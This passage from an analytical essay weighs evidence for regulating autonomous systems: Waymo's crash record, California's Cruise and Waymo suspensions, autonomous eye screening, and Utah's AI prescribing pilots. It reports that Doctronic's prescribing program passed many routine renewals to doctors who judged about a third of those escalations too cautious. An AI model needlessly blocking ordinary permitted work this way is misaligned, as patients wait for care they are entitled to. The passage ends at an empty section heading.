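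Zipper concluded more broadly that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. That claim was already doubtful for injuries, and the IIHS study, published six months later, makes the claim hard to defend for Waymo on city streets. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's transportation technology center, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and did not have the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Outsiders can use these data to redo the calculation, as IIHS did with its own method, but they still have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

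Software changes raise a harder objection. Koopman would "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a new version might drive worse than the one that built the record. Bryan Reimer of MIT raised the same doubt in November 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). A reset would have little effect on the evidence about injuries. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over that distance. A fleet that had 11 would show a reduction of between 69 and 91 percent after a single month. But a reset would remove nearly all the evidence about deaths, because human drivers would take almost three months at that mileage to reach one expected fatal crash. Crash records also can't cover software that hasn't been released yet. Waymo relies on its safety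 case for that, and describes the crash data as a check on the safety case after release.

Zipper also reports a complaint from Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, that Waymo's figures don't show how much remote staff help the cars. A regulator is approving the whole service, so it is reasonable to measure the cars and the staff together. But the record is then evidence of the service's safety only while Waymo keeps enough staff for a growing fleet.

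The benchmark partly addresses Liu's point about roads by excluding freeways for human drivers too, but the match is still imperfect. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo has published no comparison for freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. California barred the cars from freeways in November after several drove into construction zones. Waymo says those incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so even a long crash record might not have revealed the fault.

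Reimer also demands that cars become "magnitudes safer" than people if companies want to expand. More miles cannot settle whether that standard is right, because it is a claim about the error weight. Taken literally, it means a weight of at least 10, and Waymo's injury record falls well short of a tenfold improvement over human drivers.

Finally, Zipper warns that robotaxis will increase traffic. If they were 20 percent safer per mile and people traveled 30 percent more, crashes would rise by 4 percent. At Waymo's injury rate, travel would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit.

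### What other companies publish

Waymo's rivals are hard to judge because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. According to Reyes, the federal file lists 1,434 automated-driving crashes from June 2025 through July 2026, and Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them. That count indicates that Waymo drives a lot, but it can't be used to compare crash rates without each company's mileage.

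Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but Understanding AI notes that Tesla redacts almost everything of interest, including its descriptions of the crashes. From August to mid-March, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility reported two, some of them with safety drivers on board. Baidu's Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, about as many as Waymo had by late summer 2025, but the Chinese government releases no crash data.

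There is good evidence that one company's crash record is a poor guide to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, crashed significantly more often. A regulator who had approved all driverless cars based on Waymo's record would have approved Cruise's too.

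### Which thresholds the record meets

On surface streets in its five cities, Waymo meets the requirement of a positive risk balance for injuries, airbag crashes and serious injuries. It also does so for pedestrians and cyclists separately. These results do not extend to freeways, snow or other companies' cars.

Liu's respondents in Tianjin in effect demanded that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Whether Waymo's cars meet that standard depends on the type of harm. For injury crashes, they meet it with the correction for unreported crashes and narrowly miss it without. Even at the low end of the range, the safety factor is above four but below five for airbag crashes, and above five for serious injuries. Per passenger trip, counting empty miles, the factor for injuries is only about 2.8.

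But the Tianjin survey asked about deaths, and Waymo's record does not meet the demand there. Its cars have been in a third as many fatal crashes as human drivers would have been, with an uncertainty range from slightly worse than people to about 25 times as safe. Someone who started with no view about the rate and used only the fatal crashes should now be about 94 percent sure that the cars are involved in fewer of them than human drivers, but only about 19 percent sure that they are four times as safe.

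The two rules for using an error weight therefore give different answers. Under the rule for uncertain cases, the weight applies only to the loss if the cars prove worse than people. If the possible gain and loss are equal, a 94 percent chance that the cars are safer justifies release at any weight up to about 15. Under the rule for known rates, the weight applies to every death, so a regulator with a weight of 4 would need the cars' death rate to be at most a quarter of the human rate, and could not yet be confident that Waymo has reached that level.

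## Two robotaxi suspensions in California, 2023 and 2026

In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended all of Cruise's driverless service after a single crash, in which one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street, and a dispute over what the company had disclosed. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because Waymo's cars kept making the same mistake after a repair. The fault had not yet hurt anyone, and a crash record can miss such faults. Both decisions were reasonable on the evidence, but in neither case did the DMV have to consider how people would travel instead.

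### The precedent in Tempe

After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the company stopped testing in every city, and eight days later the governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking in self-driving mode.

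The crash was highly visible, but it also exposed a fault that any of Uber's test cars could have repeated. Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh that December and sold the division two years later.

### What Cruise's car did and what the company disclosed

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The other driver fled. The robotaxi braked to a stop, then pulled toward the curb with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and that it normally responded to side collisions by pulling the car out of traffic.

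The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on October 24. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public use, based on their performance, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise's staff met officials the day after the crash and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

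Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but that poor internet connections had sometimes interrupted it. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it because they expected regulators to see it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators, and found no deliberate plan to deceive them.

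The dates suggest that the dragging and Cruise's silence about it mattered more to the DMV than the collision did. The agency knew about the collision within a day but left Cruise's cars on the road for three weeks.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 cars in November, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. Over the next year it paid about $2.1 million in fines to state and federal authorities, including $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. The suspension was probably not the only reason for that decision, but Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver. According to a California State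 Assembly committee paper, Cruise is the only company that has lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone, and five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge, according to The Washington Times (2026).

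Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide the next day. It called the step voluntary and said it had told state and federal regulators, according to a company statement in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The DMV has since referred to "earlier restrictions" after the May incidents.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. All 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel had the defect. The repair was meant to make the cars better at recognizing construction zones, give those zones more priority, and slow the cars down when they detected one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff could help a car that still entered a construction zone. Every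 car had the new software by June 29.

According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, while Sataua reports that passenger trips came back gradually from late July. The state was willing to let Waymo expand in those months. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already allowed.

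Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that, despite the repair, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

A different kind of incident followed the next day on Interstate 280, during a California Highway Patrol traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, an officer with lights flashing weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash. A Waymo tried to overtake, moving briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Video of the encounter spread widely.

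The DMV changed Waymo's permits on November 11 and made the order public six days later. The agency barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active work zones. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives the agency's statement at length. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued service on surface streets.

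On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other, filed after a collision, concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a Waymo that had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo's statement that there were no injuries or collisions therefore applies only to the freeway incidents.

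Waymo finished the update for hand-directed traffic on November 6. At the end of the month it was still working on an update for closed freeway lanes, and its cars were staying off freeways in the meantime. The DMV has set no date for their return.

### How the two orders differ

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | One woman severely hurt | None in the freeway incidents |
| Disclosure | DMV accused the company of misrepresentation | DMV's statement makes no such accusation |
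| What the DMV stopped | All driverless service and testing in California | Driverless service and testing on freeways |
| Testing with a person at the wheel | Still allowed | Still allowed |
| Condition for return | Meet the DMV's requirements for reinstatement | Show that the cars can handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations |
| Result | Driverless service never returned | Ban still in force in early December |

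Disclosure is the strongest justification for the difference in scope. A regulator that knows where a fault occurs can keep the cars away from those places. But it depends on the company for much of its evidence about other places too, so a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash casts doubt on all of its reports. Cruise also had a weaker safety record than Waymo. Its driverless cars crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and in August 2023 the DMV had asked it to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire truck. Waymo has strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on surface streets, and the freeway incidents do little to weaken that evidence.

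Waymo has been open with regulators but has played down the problem in public. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". In its own filings, Waymo listed at least 24 of them and stated that every car in each recall had the defect.

### One crash or a fault in every car

Cruise's recall filing estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven about 5 million miles without a person in the car. The chance of seeing at least one such collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 percent. Averaging Cruise's crashes could not have revealed the fault beforehand, and it might have gone unnoticed for years if the woman had not been injured.

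The DMV reacted to a visible event that was also good evidence of a defect in the whole fleet. The defect alone would not have justified a long suspension, because new software could stop a car from pulling over with someone underneath it. The stronger reason to keep Cruise off the road was that officials could no longer rely on what the company told them.

Evidence of a repeatable defect in Waymo's cars emerged before any serious harm. Of the 24 incidents, 18 took place on four days, as one would expect when several cars with the same software meet the same closure. The 11 incidents in the fall involved no collisions and are closer to the safety performance indicators in UL 4600 than to anything in Waymo's crash figures.

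The failed repair is stronger evidence than the number of incidents. Waymo's cars had 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The comparison is crude because the company restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had about a sixth more cars by the fall, but a working repair should have reduced incidents much more. A repair may also have failed with school buses. Federal investigators are examining whether Waymo's late-2025 update failed to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update.

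The video of the traffic break may have led the DMV to act sooner, since the agency cited that incident alongside the construction zones. The order would have been justified without it, because by November 6 the DMV already knew about the failed repair and about the three cars that had ended up among construction workers on a single day.

People also drive into work zones. Nearly 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, most of them drivers and passengers. There is no national count of human drivers who enter a closed lane and leave without hitting anything, so the DMV had no human baseline for this mistake. Hogan supports the pause, but he says Waymo's cars avoid collisions well enough that the traffic break would probably not have ended too badly.

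### What the freeway ban costs or saves

The harm from the suspension depends on how much of Waymo's driving was on freeways and how its passengers travel now. Suppose that freeways made up a tenth of the 200 million miles a year that Waymo was driving, or 20 million miles, and that human drivers have a third as many injury crashes per mile on freeways as in Waymo's benchmark for city streets, and half as many deaths, at 0.7 per 100 million miles. Assume also that Waymo's advantage over human drivers is the same on freeways as on streets, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes and two-thirds fewer deaths, and that the detour is as long as the freeway route.

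| How people make the same trips | Injury crashes a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| In a Waymo on the freeway | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| With a human driver on the freeway | 25 | 0.14 |
| In a Waymo on surface streets | 13.5 | 0.09 |

If half the trips go to human drivers and half stay with Waymo on surface streets, the pause in all five freeway markets causes about 15 additional injury crashes and 0.07 additional deaths a year, or about one death every 14 years.

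Nobody has yet measured whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. If they are no safer, these harms disappear. Trips that moved to human drivers would be as dangerous as before, and trips that Waymo moved to surface streets would be safer, because its cars have a proven advantage there. The pause would then prevent about 6 injury crashes a year, even if no Waymo would have entered a closed lane again without it.

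The ban would also prevent about 100 incidents a year, assuming they continued at the fall's pace. With the even split of trips, the ban saves lives on balance if more than about one in 1,400 of those incidents would have killed someone. It prevents as many injury crashes as it causes if about one in seven of the incidents would have injured someone.

Eleven incidents without a collision can't settle either question. Even if 24 percent of such incidents ended in a collision, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 11. But a car that drives at speed into a lane where people are working on foot could easily kill someone in more than one of every 1,400 incidents, while an injury in one of every seven seems too high. The ban most likely causes a few more injuries than it prevents, most of them minor, and prevents somewhat more deaths than it causes, with both totals very small. It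 also removes a risk to road workers and police officers, who don't benefit from a passenger's quicker trip.

The effect on Waymo's growth could be far larger than any of this, because Waymo cannot replace much long-distance driving without freeways. The earlier estimate of 17,000 deaths for a year's delay in driverless cars taking over half of American driving implies about 1,400 deaths for a month's delay. There is little reason to expect this ban to cause such a delay, because Waymo can keep expanding on surface streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. A worker's death could also have led to a much longer interruption, as the 2023 injury did for Cruise.

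### What the DMV had to consider

California DMV regulations forbid a company to deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads without an approved permit. The state's vehicle code requires the agency to approve an application once it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe to operate there. That test covers the safety of the cars, not how dangerous the alternative is. The DMV suspended Cruise over its cars and its conduct, and "imminent hazard" likewise describes a danger from Waymo's cars. The DMV therefore did not have to estimate the harm of withholding the cars, and its public statement on the freeway ban does not include an estimate.

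In Waymo's case, an estimate would probably not have changed the decision to suspend, because the direct harms of the suspension are so small, but it might have changed the scope. Road crews close most lanes at night, so a ban from evening to early morning would have prevented many of the incursions without affecting daytime trips. However, a traffic break can happen at any hour, and after one failed repair the DMV had good reason not to rely on a narrower rule. Allowing a month of daytime freeway trips would also have saved few lives. Omitting the estimate would matter more if an agency withdrew a whole national fleet and most of the passengers went back to driving themselves.

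### How much evidence a return would take

The DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Its public conditions include no number, but the earlier assumptions suggest one. If Waymo's cars drove 20 million freeway miles a year, they entered closed lanes about once every 200,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 4,500 freeway miles a year would make the same mistake about once in 44 years.

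Waymo would need to drive about 600,000 freeway miles without an incursion to show with 95 percent confidence that its new software averages less than one per 200,000 miles. A hundred cars with specialists at the wheel, each covering 300 miles a day, would take 20 days. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 200 days. Both figures assume that incidents are independent, but Waymo's come in clusters, so miles alone are a poor measure. Waymo could test the software better by counting the closures each car encounters and sending cars to as many different ones as possible. Specialists would have to let the software decide whether to enter a closed lane, then take over before the car entered it, and the DMV would have to count every takeover as a failure.

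The agency will also have information beyond Waymo's own reports. Since July 1, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. An officer who sees a car pass a row of cones can now put it on record even if there is no crash or viral video.

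## Medical AI that decides without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorized an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the images, the first such authorization in any field of medicine. In 2026 Utah went further and began pilots in which AI programs prescribe drugs. The eye system had to meet set accuracy targets in a trial before release. The Utah programs gain independence in stages as doctors check a shrinking share of their decisions, and those checks can find common errors but not rare ones. Supporters of both argue that many patients would otherwise get care late or not at all, but the evidence for this is much stronger for eye exams than for Utah's prescriptions.

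### The eye test of 2018

Diabetes can damage the retina, and more than 24,000 Americans lose vision this way each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. The IDx-DR software lets family doctors' offices test for this damage. A staff member with four hours of training photographs both eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye doctor.

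*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system that diagnoses disease from photographs of the eye. The trial included 900 patients at ten clinics and was funded by the company behind the system. Expert graders determined the correct diagnoses from better photographs of the same eyes. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears.

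| | Level the trial had to rule out | Goal | Result (95% range) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2) | Missed 25 of 198 cases |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7) | 65 false alarms among 621 healthy patients |

The range for sensitivity extends below 85 percent, so the trial proved only that the system finds more than 75 percent of cases. Most of the cases it missed were milder. It caught 37 of the 38 cases that were judged from the photographs to threaten the patient's sight.

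### What the two goals say about the errors

The goals allow the system to miss 15 percent of ill patients and flag 17.5 percent of healthy ones. These rates are similar, but they apply to groups of very different sizes. Among participants the clinics had not recruited for being at high risk, about one in five had the disease. In 1,000 such patients, the goals allow 30 missed cases and 140 needless referrals.

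A developer can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off score at which the software refers a patient. Suppose the scores for ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the trial's result. Moving the cut-off then has these effects per 1,000 patients.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | Needless referrals | Best cut-off if one missed case is as bad as |
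|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 40 | 42 | 1.5 needless referrals |
| 87.2% | 90.7% | 26 | 74 | 3 needless referrals |
| 95% | 79% | 10 | 166 | 11 needless referrals |

For software this accurate, the sensitivity goal implies a weight on missed cases of at least about 2.5, and the specificity goal implies a weight of at most about 8. This weight compares two kinds of error by the same machine, so it is not the error weight w.

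A weight of 3 seems low. A needless referral sends the patient for an eye exam that people with diabetes are supposed to have anyway. But a missed case can lead to lost sight, although next year's test may catch it. The better argument for a high cut-off is that eye doctors are scarce, so every needless referral takes an appointment from someone else.

The human baseline is surprisingly low. Abràmoff and his coauthors cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. Even at 73 percent, if 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and half of those 200 go for an exam, ophthalmologists find 73 cases. Software that tests everyone during an ordinary visit finds 174. But those 174 people still have to see an eye doctor, and if only half of them go, 87 reach treatment and most of the gain is lost. A clinic that buys the software without arranging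 follow-up may therefore achieve little.

The software also screens for only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. A patient who mistakes a clear result for a full eye exam could be worse off than one who was never tested.

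Several competitors have followed, including EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020. The manufacturer of IDx-DR says more than 1,000 clinics use its system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. The best evidence that withholding these systems does harm comes from the randomized ACCESS trial, summarized in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent, though screening is only the first step toward treatment.

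### Utah's prescribing pilots

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive state rules for a limited trial. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The first pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Doctronic's program renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs and describes each step of a renewal. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle. The program checks pharmacy records, asks about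 side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Under the agreement, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, the doctor reviews each decision afterward. After that, doctors check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The agreement lists several measures of success, such as how often doctors agree with the program, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

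In October Utah let a program from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for a short list of topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The service starts at $4.99 a month. The pilot will last one year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). The state has asked its medical licensing board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, according to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*.

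The board learned of the first pilot, Doctronic's, only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April calling for its immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the objection only for the pilot's first stage, which was still under way seven months after the launch.

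Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The program passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who judged 31 percent of these escalations too cautious.

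A second doctor then looked at the renewals the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of the program's recommendations. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because the second doctor didn't review the renewals the first had approved. For every 100 requests, the program made about two recommendations that neither doctor accepted and about nine needless escalations. The doctors work for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review.

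### What a staged review can detect

If a program makes errors at rate e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect record. For 100 cases that rate is about 3 percent, so Nolla's program could pass its first stage without an error and still be wrong for one patient in 34.

| Patients reviewed, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 patient in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
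|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 92% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | Over 99.9% | 71% | 12% |

A three percent error rate may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, since the patient will notice and stop using it. It would be far too high for the several blood thinners on Doctronic's list. As with drug trials, a regulator should want stronger evidence when errors would do more harm, but the agreement puts every drug on the list through the same stages.

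The last stage gives patients little direct protection. Suppose Doctronic issues 10,000 renewals a month, ten of them wrong, and doctors check a tenth of all renewals at random. They will see one of the ten errors on average, and in about 35 percent of months they will see none. Over several months the sample can show whether the error rate is rising, but it doesn't help patients whose wrong renewals weren't checked.

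Errors may also be confined to one drug. If one patient in 500 takes a particular drug, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the first 250 patients will request it. Doctronic's list at first included flecainide, one of the two heart drugs that raised death rates among heart attack survivors in the trial that followed their approval. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. In May, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized several drugs on the list, the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide. People found this risk by reading the list, and they probably would not have found it by counting errors in the first few hundred renewals.

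Reviewers can also miss an error because they see only what the program has collected. If a patient does not mention a new kidney problem, the program and the doctor may both approve the renewal. The American College of Physicians therefore objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the program is safe. Measuring harm would require following patients for months and comparing them with similar people who renewed through a doctor.

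Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its escalations too cautious. That would help patients who now wait needlessly, but the count of 250 patients should then restart, just as Koopman would restart the count of Waymo's miles after a major update.

### How much error staff and patients accept

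An AI system that grades arthritis in knee X-rays misread its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, which led the hospital to ask staff how many errors they would tolerate. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled the radiology department at a morning meeting. The 44 people in the analysis would accept an average error rate of 11.3 percent from human readers and 6.8 percent from AI, which implies an error weight of about 1.7.

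That is close to the 1.6 from the study of car passengers that compared machines with acceptable human drivers, but the poll's estimate is fragile. Lenskjold and colleagues left out one respondent who would accept an error rate of 30 percent from people and 80 percent from AI. Including that person lowers the weight to about 1.4. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, so their answers about AI may partly reflect their answers about humans.

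The AI had an error rate of 13 percent in an earlier test, and human readers had 10 to 14 percent. The staff's standard for AI would therefore have excluded software about as accurate as the human readers. The eye system does better by the same standard. It misses 12.8 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for the best group of ophthalmologists in the earlier studies, so it would pass at any weight up to about 2.1.

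Specialists often want AI to do more than match their own performance. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64 percent wanted screening software to outperform the average specialist, and 80 percent wanted the same of software that only advises a specialist. The higher figure for advisory software makes sense if specialists see no reason to consult a tool that is no better than they are. It is odd if the aim is to prevent harm, since a specialist can overrule bad advice.

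Patients' answers depend on the research method. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, women were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. Two of them pointed out that an AI could repeat its mistake across many patients.

*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, published in January 2026, instead asked patients to rank combinations of features, so they had to give up one thing to get another. They cared most about the error rate and whether someone checked the result. They cared little whether a human or an AI made the decision, and were almost indifferent to whether the checker was human. This suggests an error weight near 1, although some patients wrote in their comments that nobody should use AI for this. As with the heart failure survey, the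 trade-off makes the ranking better evidence for a threshold, but these patients already had an eye disease and regular treatment, and healthy people may answer differently.

### Patients who would otherwise go without

Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that a safety analysis must count the harm that better access would prevent as well as the risk the program adds. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and this requirement could shut many of them out. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, but let them refuse. California's DMV, by contrast, did not have to estimate the harm of keeping robotaxis off freeways.

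The office also compared the program with current practice. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. But the office concedes that there are no good national figures on how closely doctors look at each renewal, so the program has no measured human baseline. It also admits that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

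To indicate the size of the benefit, the memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost. Utah has about 1 percent of the country's population, so its share of the deaths tied to that difficulty would be about 375 a year. The program could prevent only some of them, because a renewal does not make a drug affordable. People who skip their pills also tend to differ in other ways that raise their risk of dying, so the original estimate may be too high.

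A simpler test is how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Suppose the 3 percent of recommendations that neither doctor accepted were all harmful, and a wrong renewal does as much harm as a missed one. The program then does more good than harm if more than 3 in 100 of the patients it approves would otherwise have missed their medicine. If a wrong renewal is weighted five times as heavily as a missed one, the figure is 15 in 100. Both figures are probably too high, because many of the doctors' objections were requests for more information and doctors also make errors in renewals.

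Nobody knows the actual figure. People who use an online service may be the ones who could easily have called their doctor, and the state acknowledges it does not know how users differ from other patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later stages. The office should now ask every user how they would otherwise have renewed their prescription, because the case for a later stage depends on the answer.

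The American College of Physicians objects that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, says a prescriber should consider things such as overdue lab work and new drug interactions. These are good reasons to prefer an attentive doctor to the program, but they are weaker when the doctor is rushing through a queue of requests, and they do not apply to a patient who has no doctor.

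### Who pays for a mistake

A patient can sue a doctor who wrongly renews a prescription. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. But the law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether a company is responsible in the way a doctor is, mostly because the question hasn't been brought to them. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which is still unusual.

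Liability also affects how cautious a company makes its program. A patient who bleeds after a wrong renewal can sue, while one who gives up after a needless escalation probably won't. A company that pays for wrong renewals but not for needless escalations has a reason to escalate too often. If it can disclaim liability for both, its main incentive is to approve more renewals, because quick approvals bring customers back. The state can correct for too much caution by tracking needless escalations, which Doctronic's doctors already record. Wrong renewals are harder to track once doctors stop reviewing every case, so the liability rules need to be clear before then.

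## The eighteen-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

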